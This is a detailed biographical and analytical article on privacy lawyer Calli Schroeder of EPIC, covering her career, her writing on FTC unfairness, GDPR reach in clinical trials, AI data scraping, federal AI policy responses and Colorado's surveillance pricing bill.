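# Calli Schroeder: career and work in privacy law and AI policy

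## Education, private practice and roles at EPIC

Calli Schroeder is an American privacy lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit in Washington, D.C., that researches privacy and campaigns for it. She is Senior Counsel, directs the AI and Human Rights Program, and leads the Global Privacy Project, EPIC's work on privacy policy outside the United States. Before joining EPIC in 2021, she studied technology law in Colorado, spent a year as a research fellow at a professional association, and advised clients on complying with privacy law. She has written about when US law should treat a privacy violation as an injury, how far European data law reaches, and what AI companies may do with other people's data.

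Most of the public information about her career comes from short biographies that she or an employer supplied. The fullest is EPIC's *Calli Schroeder*, and conference organizers have printed much of the same text, sometimes sentence for sentence. SXSW's *Calli Schroeder*, a speaker page for the festival and conference in Austin, Texas, has a notice that participants write the programme descriptions. Agreement among several biographies is therefore little better evidence than a single one. They are probably right about degrees and job titles, which anyone could check, but they are weak on dates and contain almost nothing about what she did for clients.

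### Education and the FTC internship

Schroeder comes from Whitefish, Montana. Her bachelor's degree, from Whitworth University, is in Peace Studies, and she also minored in Philosophy and Theology. According to *Calli Schroeder*, her IAPP contributor biography, she worked briefly as a wedding singer and began to wonder whether she was breaking copyright law, which led her to technology law and then to privacy.

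Schroeder graduated from the University of Colorado Law School in 2016. While there, according to EPIC's 2021 staff page, she was Lead Student Note Editor of the *Colorado Technology Law Journal* (a "note" is an article by a law student) and a student attorney in the Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law and Policy Clinic, where students do legal work under supervision.

She also interned with Julie Brill, a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is the US consumer protection and competition agency, and it also enforces much of the country's privacy law. Its power to do so comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A deceptive practice is a claim or omission likely to mislead consumers about something important to them. An unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not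 outweigh.

Congress added those words to the 1914 Act in 1938, after the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not act against a business that hurt consumers but not its competitors. Schroeder and Cobun Keegan told that history in *Unpacking Unfairness* (2018), an article on how the FTC has measured privacy harm.

Her biographies don't date the internship. EPIC lists it after her fellowship but doesn't say it came later. An author note to *Unpacking Unfairness* mentions the internship, so she had finished it by January 2019, when the *Journal of Law, Economics & Policy* printed the article in an issue dated Winter 2018.

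### The Westin fellowship

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is a professional body for people who work on privacy and, more recently, AI governance. IAPP's *Westin Fellowship program* lists Schroeder as a fellow for 2016–2017. The one-year fellowship generally runs from August to August, according to IAPP's *The legacy of Dr. Alan Westin*, so she probably joined IAPP within months of leaving law school.

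Westin taught public law and government at Columbia University for 37 years and wrote *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), an early major book on how computers would affect privacy. The IAPP set up the fellowship in his name in 2013. *IAPP Launches Westin Fellowship with Omer Tene as Head* (Pfeifle, 2013) described it at its launch as a 12-month paid residency for recent graduates at the association's offices in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Fellows were to research privacy under Omer Tene, the IAPP's new vice president of research and education. Fellows help research and produce the association's publications, and some present their own work at its conferences.

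Schroeder's co-author, Keegan, was the other fellow for 2016–2017. The IAPP now lists him as Cobun Zweifel-Keegan. He had also interned at the FTC, in the office of another commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen. Their article appeared in an issue with five others, one of which Tene wrote with Gabe Maldoff, a Westin fellow from the year before.

### Law firm and compliance work

By January 2019 Schroeder was an associate attorney at Lewis, Bess, Williams & Weese P.C., a law firm in Colorado, where she is a member of the bar. She worked in the firm's data privacy and security practice and its intellectual property practice. The author note lists her specialties as "international data laws, surveillance issues, and general paranoia", which suggests that she wrote it herself.

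She is unlikely to have joined Lewis Bess before the fellowship ended in the summer of 2017. By that April, the firm already had an associate who handled data privacy, cybersecurity, and media and marketing, according to Go Code Colorado's speaker profile *Austin Chambers*. Chambers, like Schroeder, had studied law at Colorado and edited the *Colorado Technology Law Journal*. There seems to be no public account of Schroeder's clients or cases at the firm, or of when she left. This is fairly common for an associate, since lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, but it means that outsiders cannot judge this part of her work.

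The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, began to apply in May 2018. It can bind organizations with no office in Europe, such as those that monitor the behavior of people there, so American companies needed lawyers who understood it.

Data protection authorities are the public regulators that enforce the GDPR. Most EU countries have one, but Germany has a federal authority and others for its states. The authorities also answer questions from organizations, and their answers sometimes differ. Countries outside the EU have such authorities too, including Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

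Schroeder also worked for employers other than Lewis Bess in these years. According to EPIC, she advised clients on security and on complying with privacy law across borders, at both law firms and "compliance companies". IAPP calls the latter "compliance consulting companies". Neither names the companies.

The best clue to one of them is an early 2021 article on clinical trials, *How does GDPR apply to clinical trial sponsors outside EEA?*, in which Schroeder, Laureau and colleagues reported how European data protection authorities answered a set of questions. A team at VeraSafe, a privacy compliance firm, had sent the questions over more than six months. According to VeraSafe's *Taking privacy compliance from advice to action*, its American and European attorneys and consultants help clients comply with the GDPR and can serve as a client's data protection officer, the person who monitors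 an organization's compliance from within.

The IAPP, which published the article, lists Schroeder as Global Privacy Counsel at EPIC. She could still have worked for VeraSafe, because the IAPP seems to have updated contributors' labels as they changed jobs. It lists another contributor, Jean Van Wyk, at Absa Bank, whereas *Jean van Wyk*, a profile on the lawyers' network Legal.io, describes a privacy counsel at VeraSafe in Johannesburg.

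If Van Wyk's label shows a later employer, Schroeder's may well do so too, and she most likely worked at VeraSafe shortly before moving to EPIC. But no biography of her mentions the firm, and she could have contributed from outside it.

Whatever her exact position, the article gives some idea of the work. It ends by advising companies that sponsor trials to examine the facts of their own case, put the assessment in writing, and adjust their compliance program country by country. At EPIC, her job would be to argue for changing the law rather than to help businesses comply with it.

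### What EPIC is

David Banisar, Marc Rotenberg and David Sobel founded EPIC in Washington in 1994, according to History of Information's *Banisar, Rotenberg & Sobel Found the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)*. It began as a project that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility ran jointly with the Fund for Constitutional Government. EPIC's *Press Kit* states that the organization takes no funding from private companies or government agencies, except for matching donations from employers and attorneys' fees. EPIC's staff is small, with eleven people, including Schroeder, on the 2021 staff page and seventeen on a more recent list.

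EPIC sues for government records under the Freedom of Information Act and files amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted to a court by someone who is not a party to the case. The Supreme Court cited one of these briefs in *Riley v. California*, its unanimous decision that the Fourth Amendment protects the contents of cell phones.

EPIC also submits long comments when agencies drafting rules or guidance invite public input, and it can petition an agency to start making rules. The FTC was a particular target in the year Schroeder arrived. EPIC's *Previous Top News* (2021) mentions a petition asking the FTC to regulate commercial uses of AI and a June 2021 report on powers the agency had but was not using.

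EPIC also testifies to legislators, sometimes at the local level. In October 2026, one of its lawyers, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, testified before the New York City Council on a series of AI bills.

EPIC submits comments to regulators in its own name, and they state EPIC's position. EPIC's *Posts by Calli Schroeder* includes both announcements of these filings and analysis essays. Only the essays can safely be treated as Schroeder's own argument in her own words.

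### From global privacy counsel to program director

EPIC hired Schroeder as Global Privacy Counsel. According to its 2021 staff page, she followed international privacy developments and built relationships between EPIC and privacy experts abroad. Her colleague Ben Winters led EPIC's AI work, then called the AI and Human Rights Project, but the same page lists "artificial intelligence frameworks" among the topics Schroeder had already published on.

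By SXSW 2024 she was Senior Counsel as well as Global Privacy Counsel. The new title looks like a promotion in rank, since the description of her focus stayed word for word the same. The list of her activities had grown to include representing EPIC in international forums, drafting comments on other countries' privacy regulations, and organizing panels and webinars. An undated biography from CPDP, a European conference on computers, privacy and data protection, gives the same two titles and still does not mention her leading the AI work.

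She took on that responsibility within the next year or so. *Calli Schroeder*, a speaker page from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center at her old law school, listed her as lead of the AI and Human Rights Project by February 2025. It credits her with supervising EPIC's AI policy and strategy at every level from local to international. It is unclear when she took the post or whether anyone held it between her and Winters. She was working on AI before she had the title, and in May 2024 she posted EPIC's criticism of a US Senate plan for AI policy.

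By August 2026, EPIC listed Schroeder as Director of its AI and Human Rights Program. On its staff list, she is one of five senior staff who rank below the executive director, Alan Butler, and two deputy directors. Four of the five direct programs, and the other three programs cover consumer privacy, platform governance and surveillance. Her current biography no longer includes the title of Global Privacy Counsel, but she continues that work as lead of the Global Privacy Project.

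The two jobs differ mainly in their audience. For the Global Privacy Project, she tracks and comments on policy in other countries, speaks at conferences and deals with data protection authorities. As director of the AI program, she develops EPIC's AI policy and strategy and explains the risks of AI to lawmakers, enforcement bodies and the public. The menu on EPIC's November 2026 event page, *AI and The Future of Law, Health, Society, and Democracy*, gives a sense of the range of this work. Under AI and human rights, it lists chatbots, police use of AI, government and commercial uses, risk assessments, and the screening and scoring of individuals.

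Schroeder's roles at EPIC overlap in practice. In March 2026 her AI work was purely domestic when she testified to a Colorado House committee on a bill against surveillance pricing, in which algorithms use a person's data to set that person's prices or wages. But in June she posted EPIC's comments on the British ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, the use of software to make or shape decisions about individuals, and EPIC filed the post under both AI policy and international privacy.

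She also sits on the Steering Committee of the TransAtlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a forum in which American and European consumer groups work out joint positions. TACD lists her on its digital committee's page beside Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad, director of digital policy at the Norwegian Consumer Council. Her title there is still only Global Privacy Counsel, so she probably became involved during her first years at EPIC, before she took charge of its AI work.

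## Legal writing on privacy harms and the reach of European law

Schroeder has been writing about privacy harms since law school, often about companies that used people's data in ways those people had no reason to expect. She and Suchismita Pahi wrote *Extended Privacy for Extended Reality* (2023), an article on virtual and augmented reality that EPIC (2023) cited in comments on the metaverse. Biographies from EPIC and SXSW also list articles on intangible privacy harms and on the "false dichotomy of privacy vs. security".

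### Experiments on Facebook users

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. An algorithm hid posts containing words such as "hate" and "sad" from one group and posts containing positive words from another. Two more groups served as controls. Facebook found that the emotional tone of users' own posts shifted slightly toward that of the posts they were seeing.

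Researchers at Cornell University and the University of California, San Francisco, helped design the study and analyze the results, but only Facebook dealt with the users. This mattered legally because the Common Rule, the US policy for federally supported research on people, does not bind a private company spending its own money. The rule requires an institutional review board (IRB) to approve a study beforehand and check that subjects will give informed consent.

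In her student note *Why Can't We Be Friends?* (2016), Schroeder treated the experiment as a case of "IRB laundering", or using a company to avoid ethical review. She wanted to require outside oversight, a specific and legitimate purpose, and "as much informed consent as possible" for all experiments on people, whoever funds them.

Schroeder spends much of the note answering Facebook's defenders. Facebook's terms of use did not mention research until four months after the experiment. In her view, an earlier mention would not have helped, because consent under the Common Rule has to be specific to the study. Facebook also described the experiment as product testing. She replies that a psychology professor and a postdoctoral researcher designed it to test a hypothesis, and that a scientific journal published it.

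She gets the dates wrong in one of her explanations for the new wording, that Facebook was protecting itself after the public outcry. The outcry came when the paper appeared in June 2014, two years after Facebook changed its terms.

Schroeder disagreed with the legal scholar Michelle Meyer about research standards. By Schroeder's account, Meyer argued that working with academics may have brought the experiment more oversight than Facebook would have given it alone, and that academics should be held to lower standards. Schroeder wanted to raise the standards for companies instead, even if that meant some studies never happened.

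She accepts that companies must test products on their users, and she distinguishes research from testing partly by whether outsiders designed the study and a journal published it. This creates a difficulty for her proposal, because rules based on those criteria would reward a company for working alone and publishing nothing.

She is more convincing on self-regulation. She praised Facebook for introducing staff training and having people from several departments review research projects. But every reviewer worked for Facebook, and employees might well hesitate to object to a project that senior management wanted.

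EPIC complained to the FTC about the experiment in July 2014, seven years before hiring Schroeder. The FTC does not enforce research ethics, so it could act only by charging that the experiment was deceptive or unfair. Schroeder's next article was about the choice between those two charges.

### What makes a data practice unfair

In *Unpacking Unfairness*, Keegan and Schroeder argued that the FTC relies too heavily on deception claims in privacy cases and should give unfairness equal weight. Unfairness claims are harder to bring because of the agency's own past excesses.

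The FTC published its first test of unfairness in 1964, in a rule on cigarette advertising. Under the test, the agency considered whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury. In 1978 the agency relied on the moral part of the test when it proposed to ban television advertising aimed at children. Congress responded by barring the agency from using unfairness to write rules on advertising, and kept that restriction in place for fourteen years.

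The FTC retreated in a 1980 policy statement that gave priority to consumer injury. In 1994 Congress wrote the core of that statement into the FTC Act as today's three-part test: there must be actual or likely substantial injury, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid it, and benefits must not outweigh it.

Public policy can support a finding of unfairness but cannot be the main basis for it. Under the 1980 statement, a small injury to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. Emotional harm usually does not count as substantial.

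The FTC has often preferred deception charges because they require no weighing of costs and benefits. Keegan and Schroeder gave three reasons why this preference weakens enforcement. Deception cases depend on the idea that people form their expectations by reading privacy policies closely, but hardly anyone reads them. They also reach only companies that break their own promises, so a company can protect itself by promising little. And when the FTC stretches deception to cover disclosures that are accurate but hard to notice, it never has to ask whether the practice does more harm than good.

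Their example of the first two problems is the 2015 case against Nomi Technologies, whose product let shops track individual customers' movements. The FTC charged Nomi with deception over its online privacy policy. Most shoppers had probably never heard of Nomi, let alone read its policy. The commissioners split over whether the statement in the policy mattered to consumers, with the authors' former bosses, Brill and Ohlhausen, on opposite sides. They hardly debated whether shops should track people secretly at all.

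The third problem appears in the 2017 case against VIZIO, a television manufacturer that recorded in detail what households watched. The FTC alleged both deception and unfairness. For the unfairness claim, it stated that collecting "sensitive" viewing data had caused substantial injury, without working through the test. Ohlhausen called for a more rigorous look at what substantial injury means for information about consumers, and the FTC held a workshop on the subject that December.

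Keegan and Schroeder then looked for the reasoning that the FTC had left out. Excluding data breaches, they counted at least 28 privacy cases over two decades in which the agency alleged unfairness. Only 12 of these did not also include a deception claim.

Most of the 12 cases involved selling or sharing data. Sequoia One, for instance, sold payday loan applications, including Social Security numbers, to buyers who were not lenders. The FTC measured the injury by what the company earned from the sales, which was more than $7 million.

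Aaron's, a rent-to-own chain, illustrates the test better because no one sold anything. Several of its franchises installed hidden software on rented computers. The software could log keystrokes, take screenshots, track the computer's location and switch on the webcam.

The injury was surveillance inside the home, with a risk that the franchise would collect financial and medical information. Customers could not avoid it, since many did not know about the software and those who did could not remove it. Aaron's argued that location tracking had the benefit of helping it recover computers when customers stopped paying. Keegan and Schroeder accepted that this was useful, but the benefit could not justify tracking customers who were still paying, and it had nothing to do with the webcam. The test can thus separate the defensible part of a practice from the rest, which a charge based on a privacy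 policy would not do.

From these cases they drew three factors that seem to decide whether the FTC sees an injury:

- the nature of the data, including how sensitive it is and how much there is
- what the company does with it, such as merely collecting it, combining it with other data or passing it on
- how far the practice departs from what consumers expect

They asked the FTC to publish these factors and to explain in each complaint how it weighed costs and benefits. Companies would then know what to avoid, and the agency could pursue harmful practices that a privacy policy had disclosed.

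The three factors are plausible, but 12 cases are limited evidence for them. Five were similar suits from 2006 against sellers of phone records, and the authors' table appears to count one of these, against Integrity Security, twice. Most of the evidence also comes from allegations in FTC complaints, and courts may not accept all of them. In *Accusearch*, a judge mentioned emotional harm to people whose phone records the company had sold, some of whom were stalked. But Accusearch had not disputed the injury, so the case does little to show whether courts would accept such harm when a company contests it.

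### Putting a value on privacy

Cost-benefit analysis worked well in these cases because the companies' conduct had almost no benefit, so even a small harm outweighed it. Cornerstone, a company selling information about consumers, posted the details of more than 40,000 people on a public website, and the FTC found no business need for doing so. Nomi would have been much harder to decide this way, because shops learn something useful from tracking and the harm to any one shopper is slight.

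Keegan and Schroeder proposed recognizing that personal data has a value of its own. Companies constantly trade in it, so the FTC could use those transactions to estimate consumers' losses even when the company in question sold nothing.

An article by Joseph Cordes and Daniel Pérez in the same journal issue shows the risk in this. It reviews attempts to measure what people would pay for privacy. In one study, the typical American would pay $1.19 to hide their location from a smartphone app. In another, researchers gave shoppers gift cards. More than half of those given an anonymous $10 card refused an extra $2 to have their purchases tracked, but over 90% of those given a tracked $12 card refused to give up $2 for anonymity.

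The price people put on privacy depends heavily on whether they think they already have it. If the FTC bases its prices on a market in which companies already hold the data, those prices will probably be low.

Citron and Solove, in *Privacy Harms* (2022), described a similar problem in the courts. Privacy violations often cause slight frustration or anxiety to each of millions of people, while judges look for financial or physical injury to one person. Among other remedies, they proposed a list of harms that courts should recognize. It includes familiar ones, such as economic and reputational harm, as well as harms to autonomy, such as loss of control over one's data and "thwarted expectations". The last of these is close to Keegan and Schroeder's third factor.

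Citron and Solove also argued that many lawsuits should not require proof of harm, because harm is irrelevant to the purpose of those suits. The FTC cannot follow that advice in unfairness cases, because the 1994 law requires substantial injury, but it can take a broader view of what counts as injury.

The FTC has moved some way in that direction. In 2022 it sued Kochava, a data broker, for selling precise location data that could reveal visits to places such as clinics and shelters. A federal judge in Idaho dismissed the first complaint in 2023 for alleging too little, but in February 2024 allowed a more detailed version to proceed. The judge accepted that an invasion of privacy could be a substantial injury in itself. That is a stronger basis for intangible harm than anything in the 12 earlier cases, although the ruling only let the suit continue, and the FTC still had to prove its allegations.

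On February 26, 2026, the FTC held another workshop, on consumer injuries and benefits in the data-driven economy. The Open Technology Institute, a technology policy program at the think tank New America, filed joint comments with EPIC. Schroeder was not one of the three signers, and her name appears only in a footnote citing *Unpacking Unfairness* on loss of control over personal data.

Open Technology Institute and EPIC's *On Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy* (2026) supports putting numbers on privacy losses but warns against inferring those losses from consumers' behavior. People cannot foresee how companies will combine or resell their data, and they often have to hand it over to get a job or a bank account. One person's data can also reveal things about others who never consented. On this view, people's willingness to give up data for little in return is poor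 evidence that losing it does them little harm.

The two organizations also argued that the FTC is free to count emotional harm, because Congress left out the 1980 statement's doubts about such harm when it adopted the three-part test. The wording of the law allows this. But the Senate committee wrote in its report on the bill that emotional and other subjective harm alone should not make a practice unfair, which gives companies a good counterargument.

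Cost-benefit analysis probably helps against practices that companies cannot justify, because it forces them to name a benefit, but it is likely to hurt when the benefit is real and the FTC counts only losses with a price. Keegan and Schroeder were right to want the agency's reasoning made public, so that others can at least challenge what it has left out. Their suggestion to value the data using market transactions is weaker.

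### Clinical trials and the reach of the GDPR

European law avoids much of this difficulty because regulators can enforce the GDPR without showing that anyone suffered an injury. The GDPR applies whenever an organization within its reach handles personal data, so disputes are more often about what counts as personal data and which organizations the law covers. Clinical trials raise both questions.

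Suppose an American drug company sponsors a trial at a French hospital. The doctor in charge, the principal investigator, knows who the patients are. The company typically receives "key-coded" data, in which a code replaces each name and someone else holds the key that links codes to people. This data is pseudonymized, meaning it can be linked to a person only with additional information kept separately. Some sponsors outside Europe concluded that the GDPR did not apply to them because they could not identify the patients.

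Schroeder and colleagues put the question to 34 data protection authorities. They asked four in Germany and one each in Britain and the other countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Seven had given no usable answer by publication, around February 2021.

Sixteen authorities confirmed that the GDPR applies to a sponsor outside the area, eight said that it depends on the facts, and none said that it does not apply. Ten of the sixteen named a legal basis, nearly always Article 3(2), which covers outside organizations that offer goods or services to people in Europe or monitor their behavior. Only three pointed specifically to monitoring, the ground that Schroeder and her co-authors found compelling. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's authorities together, gives regular reporting on a person's health as an example of monitoring.

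All 24 authorities that answered said that pseudonymized data is personal data. Schroeder and her co-authors concluded that sponsors could not avoid the GDPR by arguing that they lacked the key needed to re-identify people.

The authorities agreed less about who is responsible for what. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Two organizations that decide together are joint controllers. In the authors' view, a sponsor is always a controller, and an investigator is a joint controller if they helped design the trial and a processor otherwise. An investigator who also treats the patients is a separate controller for that care.

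Most authorities that answered wanted to look at the facts of each trial. But the Czech and Maltese authorities called the two parties joint controllers, while the French and Portuguese authorities called the investigator a processor. A company running the same trial in Prague and Paris could therefore need two different sets of contracts. Most of the answers predated new guidance from the Board on these roles, so some authorities may have changed their positions since.

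The answer on pseudonymized data is now less reliable. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymized data is not necessarily personal data in every case or for everyone. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing names with codes and keeping the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors about sharing their comments with Deloitte.

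The Court held that such data might not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The data remained personal for the SRB, which had the key, so the SRB had to tell people when it collected their comments who would receive them. The case arose under a separate law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data the same way the GDPR does.

Sponsors can therefore no longer safely rely on an unqualified "yes" from 24 authorities. There was already reason for caution in 2021, because in *Breyer* (2016), a case about internet addresses, the Court had asked whether the particular website operator could realistically identify its visitors. Schroeder and her co-authors did not discuss that judgment.

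Even so, the ruling probably frees fewer sponsors than it might seem to. Sponsors commonly send monitors to hospitals to compare the coded data with patients' records, which may allow sponsors to identify patients. In a rare-disease trial, a patient's age and medical history may be enough to identify them.

A sponsor that decides how a trial runs may also be a controller of the data at the hospital, which knows the patients' names. The Court has held in other cases that a joint controller need not have access to the data. Whatever the sponsor's position, the hospital must tell patients where their coded data is going.

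## Arguments on artificial intelligence in writing, testimony and interviews

Schroeder speaks about AI mostly on EPIC's behalf, and readers can easily mistake her colleagues' arguments for hers. For example, EPIC lists an essay on web scraping among her posts, but Justin Sherman wrote it. The posts on federal AI policy have no byline on their own pages. Her own words are easier to find in her work on a Colorado bill and in comments to journalists. Her EPIC biography also mentions an article on "artificial intelligence frameworks" and interviews on C-SPAN and Fox 32 Chicago, but it does not include the article's title or what she said on air.

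### Scraping the web to train AI

Web scraping is the automated copying of material from websites, often on a large scale and without asking the people the material is about. Companies use it to gather text for training large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

*Scraping for Me, Not for Thee* (Sherman, 2025) begins with a dispute over DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a new chatbot model in January 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had gained "unauthorized" access to OpenAI's data. They suspected distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. OpenAI said that Chinese companies were constantly trying to distill leading American models, and that it needed to work with the US government to protect those models.

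Sherman, a scholar in residence at EPIC, thought the accusation might be true and wanted to wait for more evidence. But OpenAI was complaining about conduct very like its own. It had allegedly scraped *New York Times* articles, used the text of copyrighted books and transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos, in many cases without permission.

Hypocrisy doesn't show that scraping is wrong, and Sherman spends much of the essay answering the defense that scraping is necessary. He objects that language models aren't necessities like food, and that they aren't inevitable, because people choose to build them. This reply is weak if a company means only that it knows no other way to make a model this good.

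Sherman's stronger argument is that the phrase "necessary for building an LLM" takes the model for granted, so nobody weighs the harm to the people whose data went into it. By the same reasoning, he writes, it would be "necessary" to photograph every American for a national facial recognition system. He accepts that a company could argue in good faith that its model justifies that harm, but the company would have to make that argument.

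AI companies can reply that they copied only what anyone could read, and that copying it for training is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without the owner's permission. They need such a defense because collecting training data generally involves the copyright owner's right of reproduction, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026).

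Fair use is a defense against claims by a text's copyright owner. It doesn't address the privacy of the people the text describes, who usually have no copyright in it. If a newspaper sold OpenAI a license to its whole archive, the people named in the articles would have no more privacy than before.

Public availability is a better answer to the privacy objection, since people who post publicly accept that strangers may read their posts. Many US state privacy laws exempt publicly available information, although the GDPR has no such general exemption. In *The Great Scrape*, Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog accept that scraping makes web search and much research possible, but argue that scraping for AI can harm people and seems hard to reconcile with many privacy laws. Someone who wrote on a forum fifteen years ago expected people to read the post but could hardly have expected it to help train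 a chatbot. That gap between expectation and use would count against the companies under the account of injury that Schroeder and Keegan gave in *Unpacking Unfairness*.

Schroeder has also criticized Shift, an AI company that cleaned New York apartments for free in return for recordings made inside them. In passages from a June 2026 BBC report that EPIC reprinted, she called this "a diabolically creative way to sell privacy invasion". She described the free cleaning as "a pittance" compared with the profit the company might make from the data, and warned that the resulting technology could one day put cleaners out of work.

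One household's recordings are probably worth little on their own, so the comparison with the company's profit makes the bargain look worse than it is. Her stronger point is that people "wildly underestimate" how much sensitive information such recordings pick up. If they do, their agreement is poor evidence that they knew what they were giving away.

### Federal AI policy

Between May 2024 and March 2026, EPIC published four responses to federal AI policy that it lists under Schroeder's name. It is unclear how much of the wording is hers. In all four, EPIC argues that AI is already hurting people and that the government is promoting the technology without protecting them.

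The first was about a roadmap for AI legislation that four senators, including the majority leader, Charles Schumer, published in May 2024. According to Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024), they wanted Congress to spend $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense. They also called for a comprehensive privacy law, transparency requirements and protection against discriminatory uses of AI. Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported that tech companies widely welcomed the light approach to regulation and the promised spending, while civil society groups complained of a lack of detail.

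EPIC's *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024) called the Senate plan a roadmap for developing AI, not regulating it. That undersells the plan, which included a privacy law, though the complaint that it lacked detail was reasonable. Days later, EPIC and 52 other organizations and advocates released a "shadow report" that gathered a decade of research and advocacy on AI's harms.

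The next response came after Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety on January 20, 2025. Three days later, Trump told advisers to look for actions taken under the old order that might obstruct the new policy, according to The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. EPIC's post combines the two steps. Trump's stated purpose in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was to keep the country's lead in AI, with systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A supporter at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Washington Examiner that the rollback would clear a path for innovation.

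EPIC (2025) replied that there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had held AI back. This is partly fair, but Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, too short to show much about innovation either way. EPIC also objected that the administration had removed the safeguards without proposing others. EPIC pointed to its own scorecard for evaluating AI bills but did not propose a replacement for the order.

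In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a free-market advocacy group, supported the request on the grounds that many rules are older than modern AI and can unintentionally slow down useful tools.

EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* argued that if lawmakers did not have AI in mind, the law probably has gaps, and the OSTP should instead ask what rules to add. EPIC compared AI with drugs and airlines, which the government has long regulated for safety. It also argued that repealing rules punishes companies that spent money on compliance and rewards those that broke the law. It urged the OSTP to withdraw the inquiry.

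EPIC is right that a question about obstacles will produce a one-sided list. But the office asked only about rules that "unnecessarily" hinder AI, and the quotation in EPIC's post announcing its comment omits that word (EPIC, 2025). EPIC could have used the comment to name the specific rules it considered essential, but it mentioned only broad categories, such as antidiscrimination law.

The comment has the longest list of AI harms in the four responses. The list includes biased decisions about housing and jobs, scams, deepfake pornography, disinformation, and companion chatbots linked to teenagers' suicides. It omits loss of control, the possibility that people become unable to direct or stop advanced AI. The omission does not show what Schroeder thinks of that risk, because EPIC was answering a question about existing regulation and the comment has no named signatory.

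On March 20, 2026, the Trump administration sent Congress an AI policy framework of more than two dozen recommendations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) lists its themes as child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. The administration wanted a single federal standard to replace competing state AI rules. The White House argued in *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) that a national policy would help American industry win the AI race and spread the benefits to everyone. One standard would be simpler for companies that operate in many states. The legal blog Subject to Inquiry called the framework a serious, if incomplete, attempt at coherence.

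In *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), EPIC objected that states had passed AI protections because Congress had not. The administration would leave general consumer protection and child safety laws in place, but EPIC saw no such exception for state laws on privacy or AI. It also found no general privacy protection in the framework. The post's harshest lines, about "dangerous AI systems", quote Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, but they appear without Butler's name on the list of Schroeder's posts.

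EPIC wanted Congress to write rules on safety, transparency and human rights instead. Its objection is most persuasive against overriding state law before comparable federal law exists. The framework needed legislation to take effect. Less than two months later, Colorado's legislature passed a surveillance pricing bill that Schroeder had supported.

### Surveillance pricing and wages in Colorado

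The bill, HB26-1210, would have barred companies from using an algorithm's analysis of "surveillance data" as a substantial factor in the price they charged an individual or the wage they offered. The term covered data from observation, inference or surveillance that related to the characteristics, online behavior or biometrics of a person or a group the person belonged to.

The final version, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), left room for different prices if a company could demonstrate that they came from, among other things:

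- differences in cost, such as delivery distance
- discounts on publicly disclosed terms, for example for teachers or bulk buyers
- loyalty rewards on equal terms for all members
- offers to customers who complained or asked to cancel
- discount programs based on financial need

Individualized wages could depend only on seniority and on data directly related to a worker's tasks. Employers would have had to disclose what data their algorithms used and let workers challenge it.

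Schroeder testified before the House Business Affairs and Labor Committee on March 12, 2026. She said Coloradans "reasonably expect to pay the same prices as their neighbors", expect fair pay, and do not expect companies to exploit their data "to more efficiently empty their wallets" (EPIC, 2026).

She and three colleagues signed EPIC's April 21 letter to a Senate committee, which makes the argument more fully. One of them, Tom McBrien, testified before the committee for EPIC the same day. The letter begins with the economics. Retailers have always wanted to charge each customer as much as that customer would pay, but until recently they had to set one price for a whole market. Now they can buy profiles from data brokers, who sort people into categories such as expectant mothers or people with symptoms of depression, and can use algorithms to infer what each person will pay.

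The letter explains why the bill could not just exempt discounts. Many people would call it unfair for a shop to charge some customers $5.99 for a six-pack and others $7.99 based on their personal data. The shop can get the same result by raising the price to $7.99 for everyone and sending a $2 coupon only to customers who would otherwise not buy. Eagle Eye, which sells personalized promotions to retailers, advertises that it helps them avoid "over-discounting customers who would have purchased anyway".

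But the example also supports the other side, because the customers who get the coupon are the most sensitive to price, and many of them will have less money than those who pay in full. Elsewhere in the letter, the signers argue that surveillance pricing often targets people who can least afford to pay more. Both can happen, since an algorithm might also charge more to a poor person who urgently needs a product. Which effect is larger depends on the product and on what the price would have been if everyone paid the same, and the letter has little evidence on this.

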